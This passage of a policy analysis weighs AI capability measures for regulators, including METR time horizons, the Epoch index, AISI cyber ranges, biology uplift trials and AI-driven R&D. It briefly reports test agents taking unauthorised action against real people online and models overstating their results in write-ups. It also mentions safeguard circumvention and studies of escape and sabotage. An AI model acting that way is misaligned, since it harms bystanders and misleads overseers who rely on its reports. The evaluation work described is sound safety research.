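Having people attempt longer tasks is expensive. At $150 an hour, a rate METR assumed in a later study, the 2,529 hours of work in the original paper would cost about $380,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a hundred 40-hour tasks would take about 16,000 hours of skilled work and cost $2.4 million, and many of the attempts would fail.

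That later study introduced the expenditure horizon, a measure without a pass mark. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement; below it, the agent is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real progress, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

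METR extended its main evaluation on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

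### Has general progress sped up?

Public data show a clear acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by a smaller amount, 40%, starting in October 2024.

A rough check using Epoch AI's table gives a similar result. The best score rose from 109.0 in December 2021 to 127.3 in April 2024, or 7.8 points a year, and then to 154.0 in November 2025, or 16.6 points a year. But the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the starting point. GPT-4 had already scored 125.8 in March 2023, so starting there would make the earlier period look almost flat and the acceleration more than tenfold. Scores for the oldest models are also very uncertain. The December 2021 score, for Google's GLaM, has an interval of 89 to 116.

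METR's time-horizon data roughly match these rates. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 7.8 points a year equals a doubling every seven or eight months, and 16.6 points a year equals a doubling every three or four months. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In Lee's list, the horizon grew from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling about every four months, so the faster pace doesn't depend on the noisy result for Opus 4.6.

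This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both series rely heavily on the same kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, whose checkable answers suit reinforcement learning. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, in which models work without external tools. However, it had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a real acceleration. The evidence suggests that AI progress accelerated on tasks with checkable answers, but nobody has shown the same for work that requires judgement.

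Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Their arrival can't account for all of it, because the best score had already risen about five points between April and September 2024, when OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview.

The public record for 2026 shows continued fast progress but no second jump. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place among 198 models with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. This is a gain of seven points in seven months, or about 12 a year. Given the size of the intervals and the refitting, it is compatible with the pace of 2024 and 2025. Progress may be faster when unreleased models are counted. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's pace has doubled since October 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, but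 that this is clear only when its internal models are included.

Gregory Lewis doubts that anyone can properly answer whether AI progress is accelerating. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), he argues that words such as "accelerating" require a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature, and that no measure of AI has this property. A small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Epoch AI partly concedes the point, warning that the things people care about need not rise in step with its index.

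Regulators can largely avoid having to decide which axis is right if they plan around when models will reach a particular level. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Reaching it from 12 hours in February 2026 would take 3.8 more doublings. Models would get there around May 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, or in spring 2027 if they doubled every four months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, models would get there in early 2029 at the old pace.

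### Tidy tasks and real work

The most common criticism of the time horizon is that its tasks are unrealistic. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways they differ from ordinary work, all of which METR had disclosed. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

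Kwa and colleagues at METR scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR adds that performance drops substantially when somebody judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR's evidence therefore supports the trend better than it supports the number of hours. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy, and the November results on judgement are a reason to doubt that the trend carries over to all work.

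Familiarity with the project explains part of the gap. METR's human testers get the same instructions as the AI and have never seen the project before. When METR had contractors who were new to its software repeat fixes to it, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A 16-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced insider one to three hours.

That is close to what OpenAI sees in its own research. *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at 80% success instead and finds a much larger discrepancy. Agents reached that level only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating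 from the ECI and METR's horizons gives task lengths 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Lack of context can explain a factor of 18 at most, so real work seems to reduce reliability more than it reduces the length of task an agent can sometimes finish. Success rates from real workplaces are therefore better evidence than METR's horizons for rules on how much human supervision an agent needs.

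### Half the time, and half of which tasks?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low and arbitrary bar when unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI. Marcus adds that the task suite seemed too easy at 50% but still left room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. METR replies that horizons at 50% and 80% have followed very similar trends, and that measuring 99% would require many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result, since no model could score above 98% if one task in fifty were broken.

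METR's reply is a sound defence of the trend, but a regulator often needs to know how long the time horizon is, not just how fast it is growing. The right success rate for measuring it depends on the harm. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised with the accounts needs something like 99%. A criminal who can try a hundred targets may need only 5%, and on METR's curve the 5% horizon is longer than the 50% horizon by the same factor as the 95% horizon is shorter.

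The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success on 97% of the tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, repeated attempts can't raise that share much above two thirds. Someone assessing misuse should therefore ask which tasks a model ever completes, even if it usually fails at them.

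### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

Witkin also argues that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This addresses doubts about their competence but not about bias in the sample. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Valid times are missing most often for the longest tasks, which matter most for assessing the newest models.

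Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at Berkeley, then tested whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. They reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and compared that with the time people take. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

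The correction changes some models' time horizons considerably, especially those between 2 and 15 minutes, but it has little effect on the overall trend. Plotting the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them to minutes, gives a chart almost identical to the one METR published. METR's curve is therefore a fairly good record of how ability at software tasks has grown, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

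Nobody knows whether the relationship holds for tasks longer than about 30 hours. It could have another flat stretch, where horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement, or a steep one, where progress would seem to stall. The relationship also fails in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, where human time had little to do with AI success, and a study that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A regulator who wanted a time horizon for legal or medical work would first have to check the relationship in that field.

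### The OECD's levels for non-specialists

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 for policymakers in education, work and other areas who don't follow benchmarks. The indicators are nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, each with a written description. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means matching the full range of human ability.

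More than 50 experts in computer science and psychology worked on the scales over about five years. Experts rate current AI by comparing the best systems with the descriptions. They use benchmark results where suitable tests exist and their own judgement where they don't, which is often the case for abilities such as social interaction. The first ratings put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, with language at 3 and problem solving at 2.

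The descriptions are in ordinary language, so a minister can read them and disagree with them. They also cover robotics and social skills, which the ECI and METR's tasks mostly leave out. An uneven profile is more informative for labour policy than one overall score, because care home work and accounting depend on different abilities.

The drawback is that the ratings can lag behind AI progress. When the OECD released the indicators as a beta version, the ratings described AI as it stood in late 2024, about half a year earlier. In late 2024, o1 had a time horizon of 40 minutes. By February 2026, METR's estimate for the leading model was 18 times as long. An official who uses a rating should check its date first, and should not assume that an unchanged level means little progress. The scale has only five steps between solved problems and full human ability, so AI can improve a great deal within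 one level.

### Choosing a measure for a decision

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon | OECD scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Once a model has four benchmark results | At least one to two weeks of testing per model; months when harder tasks are needed | Rounds of expert review |
| Readability | Scores mean nothing alone | Hours are familiar but easy to misread | Plain descriptions |
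| Main cost | Running benchmarks and collecting scores | Skilled people's time on long tasks | Experts' time |
| Scope | Broad, mostly text, mathematics and code | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity | Nine abilities, including physical ones |
| Decision it could support | Reviewing a compute threshold | Reviewing rules for agents that work unsupervised | Setting priorities for education, labour and long-term legislation |

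The ECI suits the first of these decisions because regulators can compare it with training compute. If a model below the compute threshold scores within, say, five points of the best model above it, the threshold no longer separates the two groups by ability, and officials should review it. They could run this check every few months at little cost.

Regulators could also use the index to estimate how soon an ability at the frontier will reach other developers. The highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's table for 2025, Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, which is 8.7 points below Gemini 3 Pro. At 16.6 points a year, that is a lag of about six months, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven. But Qwen3-Max's interval ran from 139.5 to 152.5, and that uncertainty alone means the lag could be anywhere from one to ten months.

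For rules on unsupervised agents, METR's 80% horizon is a better trigger than its 50% horizon. It is closer to the reliability such agents need, and the existing tasks can measure it for longer as models improve. The trigger should only start a review, because the tasks cover one field and are easier than real work.

Before writing either measure into a rule, a government should consider who produces it. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that METR has about 30 people, relies mainly on philanthropy, and receives free computing credits from the AI companies whose models it tests. METR doesn't promise complete coverage, and its results page lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a horizon. If a legal review depended on a METR result, a developer could avoid the review just because METR hadn't had time to test its model. A public agency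 could take over the calculation quickly, because METR publishes its analysis code and raw results. But the tasks would be harder to replace, because METR keeps most of them private. The agency would have to buy access to them or pay people to work through new ones.

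## Testing models for specific dangerous abilities

A test of one dangerous ability can show whether a model could break into a hospital's computers or help an amateur with dangerous biology, which a general index can't. The test is narrower, but officials can use a bad result to decide what to prepare for. A three-point rise in the ECI doesn't point to any particular action, whereas after a jump in hacking ability officials can press companies to fix weaknesses faster.

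Evaluators can also base such tests on the wording of a rule. Under OpenAI's safety policy, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. An evaluator can turn that definition almost directly into a test by building a well-defended network and giving the model only a general goal.

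### Tasks, simulations and trials with people

Automated tasks are the cheapest tests. Each covers one skill, and a program marks the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 short cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the easiest as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest as work for someone with ten years in the field. No model could complete the hardest tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

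A real attack combines dozens of such skills over hours or days. To test whether a model can do this, AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and leaves the model to work towards a goal without human help.

A human uplift trial measures what people can do with AI's help, which neither of the methods above does. It gives one group access to AI and a similar group only the internet, then compares what they achieve. These trials test people because a beginner may ask the AI the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer.

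### The UK's cyber ranges in 2026

AISI's smaller range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. A second early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial control systems. Zero Energy, the hardest, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research.

| Results published | Model | Range | Runs completed successfully |
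|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
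| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cover a later version of a model that failed Cooling Tower in April. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the developer hasn't announced a new model.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and, unlike in its earlier ranges, planted no route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Twelve successes in twelve runs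 don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

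### How far the result applies to real networks

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company's network. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The range had automated protection but no security staff to detect and respond to intruders, and AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in defences because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. Because of this error, nobody knows whether the newer models could have got in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, though, the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

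The lack of internet access and human guidance also held the models back, and AISI thinks that bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results. It therefore wants people to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That reading is reasonable for this network, but it doesn't apply to one with an alert security team, which the models never faced.

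Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, Help Net Security reports. But many real networks are less secure than the simulated one. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

Testing a model without its safeguards measures what it could do if someone got round them, even if the company sells the model with them. It also gives advance notice of what will soon be available without safeguards, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove them. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A regulator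 can therefore use the Zero Energy result to set a rough deadline for improving defences, whatever OpenAI does to control its own product.

### Why pass-or-fail scores give little warning

A model must get every step right to complete a range, so its pass rate can stay near zero while its abilities improve a great deal. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance p of getting past each one, and the run ends at the first failure. Then:

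chance of finishing = p<sup>32</sup>

average steps completed = p + p<sup>2</sup> + … + p<sup>32</sup>

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 73% |

When a model's chance of completing each step rises from 80% to 90%, the average number of steps it completes more than doubles, but ten test runs would probably still produce no complete success. A further rise to 99% increases its chance of finishing the whole task from 3% to 73%. Officials who saw only the pass rate would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

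Because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one it fails, the jump can be even sharper. If one step is beyond a model's ability, the model's pass rate stays at zero however many times it tries, and the next model may pass that step on every run. Something like this may have happened on Zero Energy, where the pass rate went from zero to 100% with no published result in between.

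Partial scores show progress that pass/fail results miss. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, never completed the 32-step test The Last Ones, but it got halfway on average, which was a good reason to expect that a model would complete it soon. Mythos Preview did so in April. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators group the steps into nine milestones and score progress towards the goal continuously.

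A large set of separate challenges can serve the same purpose. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave models 226 challenges grouped by expected difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Irregular's challenges also show a large improvement, but they measure its size and leave room to measure the next model.

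Zero Energy is harder to score this way, because evaluators can't list the steps of a route they didn't plan. They could still count how many of the network's three separate parts a model takes over. Cost and time remain useful measures even once every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% below GPT-6 Astra's, an improvement the pass rate could not show.

AISI also uses its short tasks for another graded measure. Much as METR does, it estimates how long a task a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The revision gave warning before the April results, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and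 AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on computation, so even a graded test can't measure further progress once models reliably solve its hardest tasks.

Evaluators therefore need to start building harder tests early. Only two months passed between the release of Opus 4.6 and the first time a model completed The Last Ones, while Zero Energy took five months to build. An agency that waited until a model was halfway through The Last Ones before starting on Zero Energy would have finished three months late.

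### What a laboratory trial found in biology

Cybersecurity suits automated testing because the real harm also happens on computers. In biology, a beginner can spoil an experiment even when the model's advice is correct. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience.

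For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that model parts of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant.

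This result doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising success from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues pooled results across the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a fivefold improvement for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a twofold one. It provides no estimate for trained biologists. The trial also doesn't show how many people could do the whole job, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine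 the tasks into one project. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Partial progress was again more informative than the final score. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. If better models help people past the last obstacles, the overall completion rate could rise quickly, much as it did on the cyber ranges.

The effect of AI looked far larger in tests done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. Models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting the most out of the models. The laboratory trial also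 tested practical skills, which on-screen tests leave out, and participants in both of its groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A regulator should treat a high on-screen score as a reason to investigate, not as an estimate of what amateurs can do in a laboratory.

### The age and cost of uplift trials

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By publication, the models that participants used at the start, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, were almost eight months old or older, and by December 2026 they were about a year and a half old. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot too small to give a significant result, tested o1 and appeared about a year after o1's release. Officials deciding on a model that a developer wants to release next week can't wait for this kind of evidence.

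Each trial also takes a great deal of human time. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. Across all participants, that came to about 22,600 hours, nine times the working time METR collected for its original set of tasks.

Past trials don't establish a trend either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials from 2023 to 2026 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. Another reported a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold improvement with Claude Sonnet 4. These studies used different tasks, people and comparisons, so regulators can't use the differences in their results to measure how fast AI is improving.

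To use uplift as an indicator, a government would have to repeat a trial at regular intervals with the same tasks and similar participants. Counting the steps each participant completes would give a useful result even if few participants finish. Between trials, officials could run on-screen tests on every new model. After a few rounds, they would know roughly how much uplift to expect in a laboratory from a given rise in on-screen scores.

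### What the UK institute tests and publishes

AISI tested more than 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025 but mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Besides cyber ability, AISI's publications cover chemistry and biology, persuasion, escape from closed test environments, and whether models would sabotage safety research.

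The AI Security Institute's (AISI) Trends Report of December 2025 was its first public account of how results had changed over time. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main figures. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks, the second-easiest level, had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%. The Trends Report also tracked safeguards. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had increased from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

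The department also announced that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. Two months later, Hong and colleagues reported a less dramatic result. In their trial, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that was close to statistical significance. Both findings can be true, because AI may help with some procedures and not others. A regulator who reads that AI helps non-experts should ask which tasks people completed and how many would have managed without it.

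The government said the Trends Report would become a regular publication, but AISI's list of publications showed no second edition by autumn 2026. Newer results have appeared in separate posts on particular models and abilities. Even a yearly report would be too slow for cybersecurity. The first edition gave a doubling time of about eight months for some cyber tasks. AISI had replaced that estimate internally by February, but the public did not learn of the new figure until May.

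Testing has its own risks. In July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the tighter controls on internet access that followed.

### Who gets to test a model before release

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, focuses on national security and evaluates models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, staff from other agencies may take part, and testing can happen in classified environments. CAISI can therefore examine dangers that it could not safely describe in public, but outsiders can't use most of this work to follow AI progress. The classified benchmarks under the June executive order have the same problem.

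Both institutes depend on developers' cooperation, and the UK institute also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 that month without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before release.

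If AISI can't test the strongest model of a given month, its published results will show slower progress than there was, followed by a jump when it regains access. It should therefore publish the names of important models it couldn't test, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a lack of progress.

The two governments could fill some gaps by running the same tests under the same conditions. They have tested models together, including an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In a joint assessment in July 2026, they found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. If CAISI ran The Last Ones with AISI's computing limit and scoring rules, its result for a model that Britain couldn't test could be added directly to the British series. CAISI would need to share only the number of steps the model completed, not how it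 completed them.

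## Measuring how far AI speeds up its own development

If AI does more of the work of building its successor, every other indicator changes faster. New models arrive sooner, compute thresholds go out of date sooner, and evaluators have less time to build the next test.

A review period fixed in law suits a certain pace of AI progress. If that pace doubles, California's yearly recommendation has to cover what used to be two years of change, and each of the EU's four-year reviews has to cover what used to be eight. Compute filters also become outdated sooner. A threshold set low enough to last 25 months at the old pace would last less than 13 if training methods improved twice as fast.

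By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI had started to speed up its own development at one company. METR, given unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published version.

### How a tenfold gain shrinks

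Companies publish figures on three different things: the share of research tasks AI does, how productive researchers are, and how fast models improve. A large gain in task speed usually becomes a much smaller gain in progress. The first reduction follows from a simple formula:

researcher's speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of working time that AI helps with, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times as fast, the researcher finishes all of it 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the researcher would only be twice as fast overall, because the other half takes as long as before.

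Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't give them more chips. Suppose, for illustration, that research output rises with the square root of researchers' productivity when their computing power stays the same. Larger training runs also contribute to AI progress, so the table assumes that better methods account for 70% of it, the middle of the 60% to 80% range in *My picture of the present in AI*.

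| Stage | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks | AI helps with half of the work | 10 |
| Researcher | The other half takes as long as before | 1.8 |
| Research output | Rises with the square root of productivity | 1.35 |
| Overall progress | 70% comes from better methods | 1.24 |

On these assumptions, AI would have to make researchers about six times as productive to double overall progress.

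The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) relays an Anthropic researcher's account that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI they try far more ideas. If some of those ideas turn out to be important, the gain is larger than the formula estimates.

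### What counts as AI's share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic released a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development (AI R&D) its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

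More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so much of it was only one level short of AL4. A modest gain in reliability could move a lot of that work to AL4 at once, so the rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much changed in six months. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data to forecast that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. But full automation requires AI to find the problem and decide what to do about it as well as carry out the work. Fast growth at AL4 is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do all of this.

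Anthropic's reliance on Claude to build the index is a bigger problem. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If Claude overrates AI's contribution, the index is too high. A new version of the grader could also change the index even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

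An outside team could check the grading with fairly little work. Only 378 of the categories are at the finest level, few enough for people to rate them all. The team could instead rate a random sample of 400 tasks, which would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points.

The share of tasks that AI leads can also rise because new tasks are added to the list. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and AI makes another 35 small ones worth doing and leads all of them. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, without having taken over anything that people did before. A regulator should ask for the share on a fixed list of tasks as well as on the current one.

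OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed at research tasks that staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) also gives rates by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The success rate depends on what researchers choose to delegate. If they give better agents harder tasks, it can stay flat even as AI does more of the work. OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% have different denominators, so they can't show which company has automated more.

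Neither figure measures whether AI can come up with an important idea. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. A test like this stops working once the answer enters the training data, so a regulator who wanted to repeat it would need new unpublished discoveries, which AI companies have more of than anyone else.

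### Asking researchers how much faster they are

Productivity is hard to measure, even with a company's full records. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code a day as before AI coding tools became widely used. Tom's Hardware adds that Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, and notes that nobody had audited these figures, which appeared days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

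Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, so the gain is smaller if AI uses more lines to do the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Survey results depend on the question asked. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median speedup of three times with AI, but said the value of their work rose by only 1.4 to 2 times. Both could be true if people spend some of the time they save on less important things. People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. During the period covered by METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, although they felt faster.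 That result is too old to describe current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. In its review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

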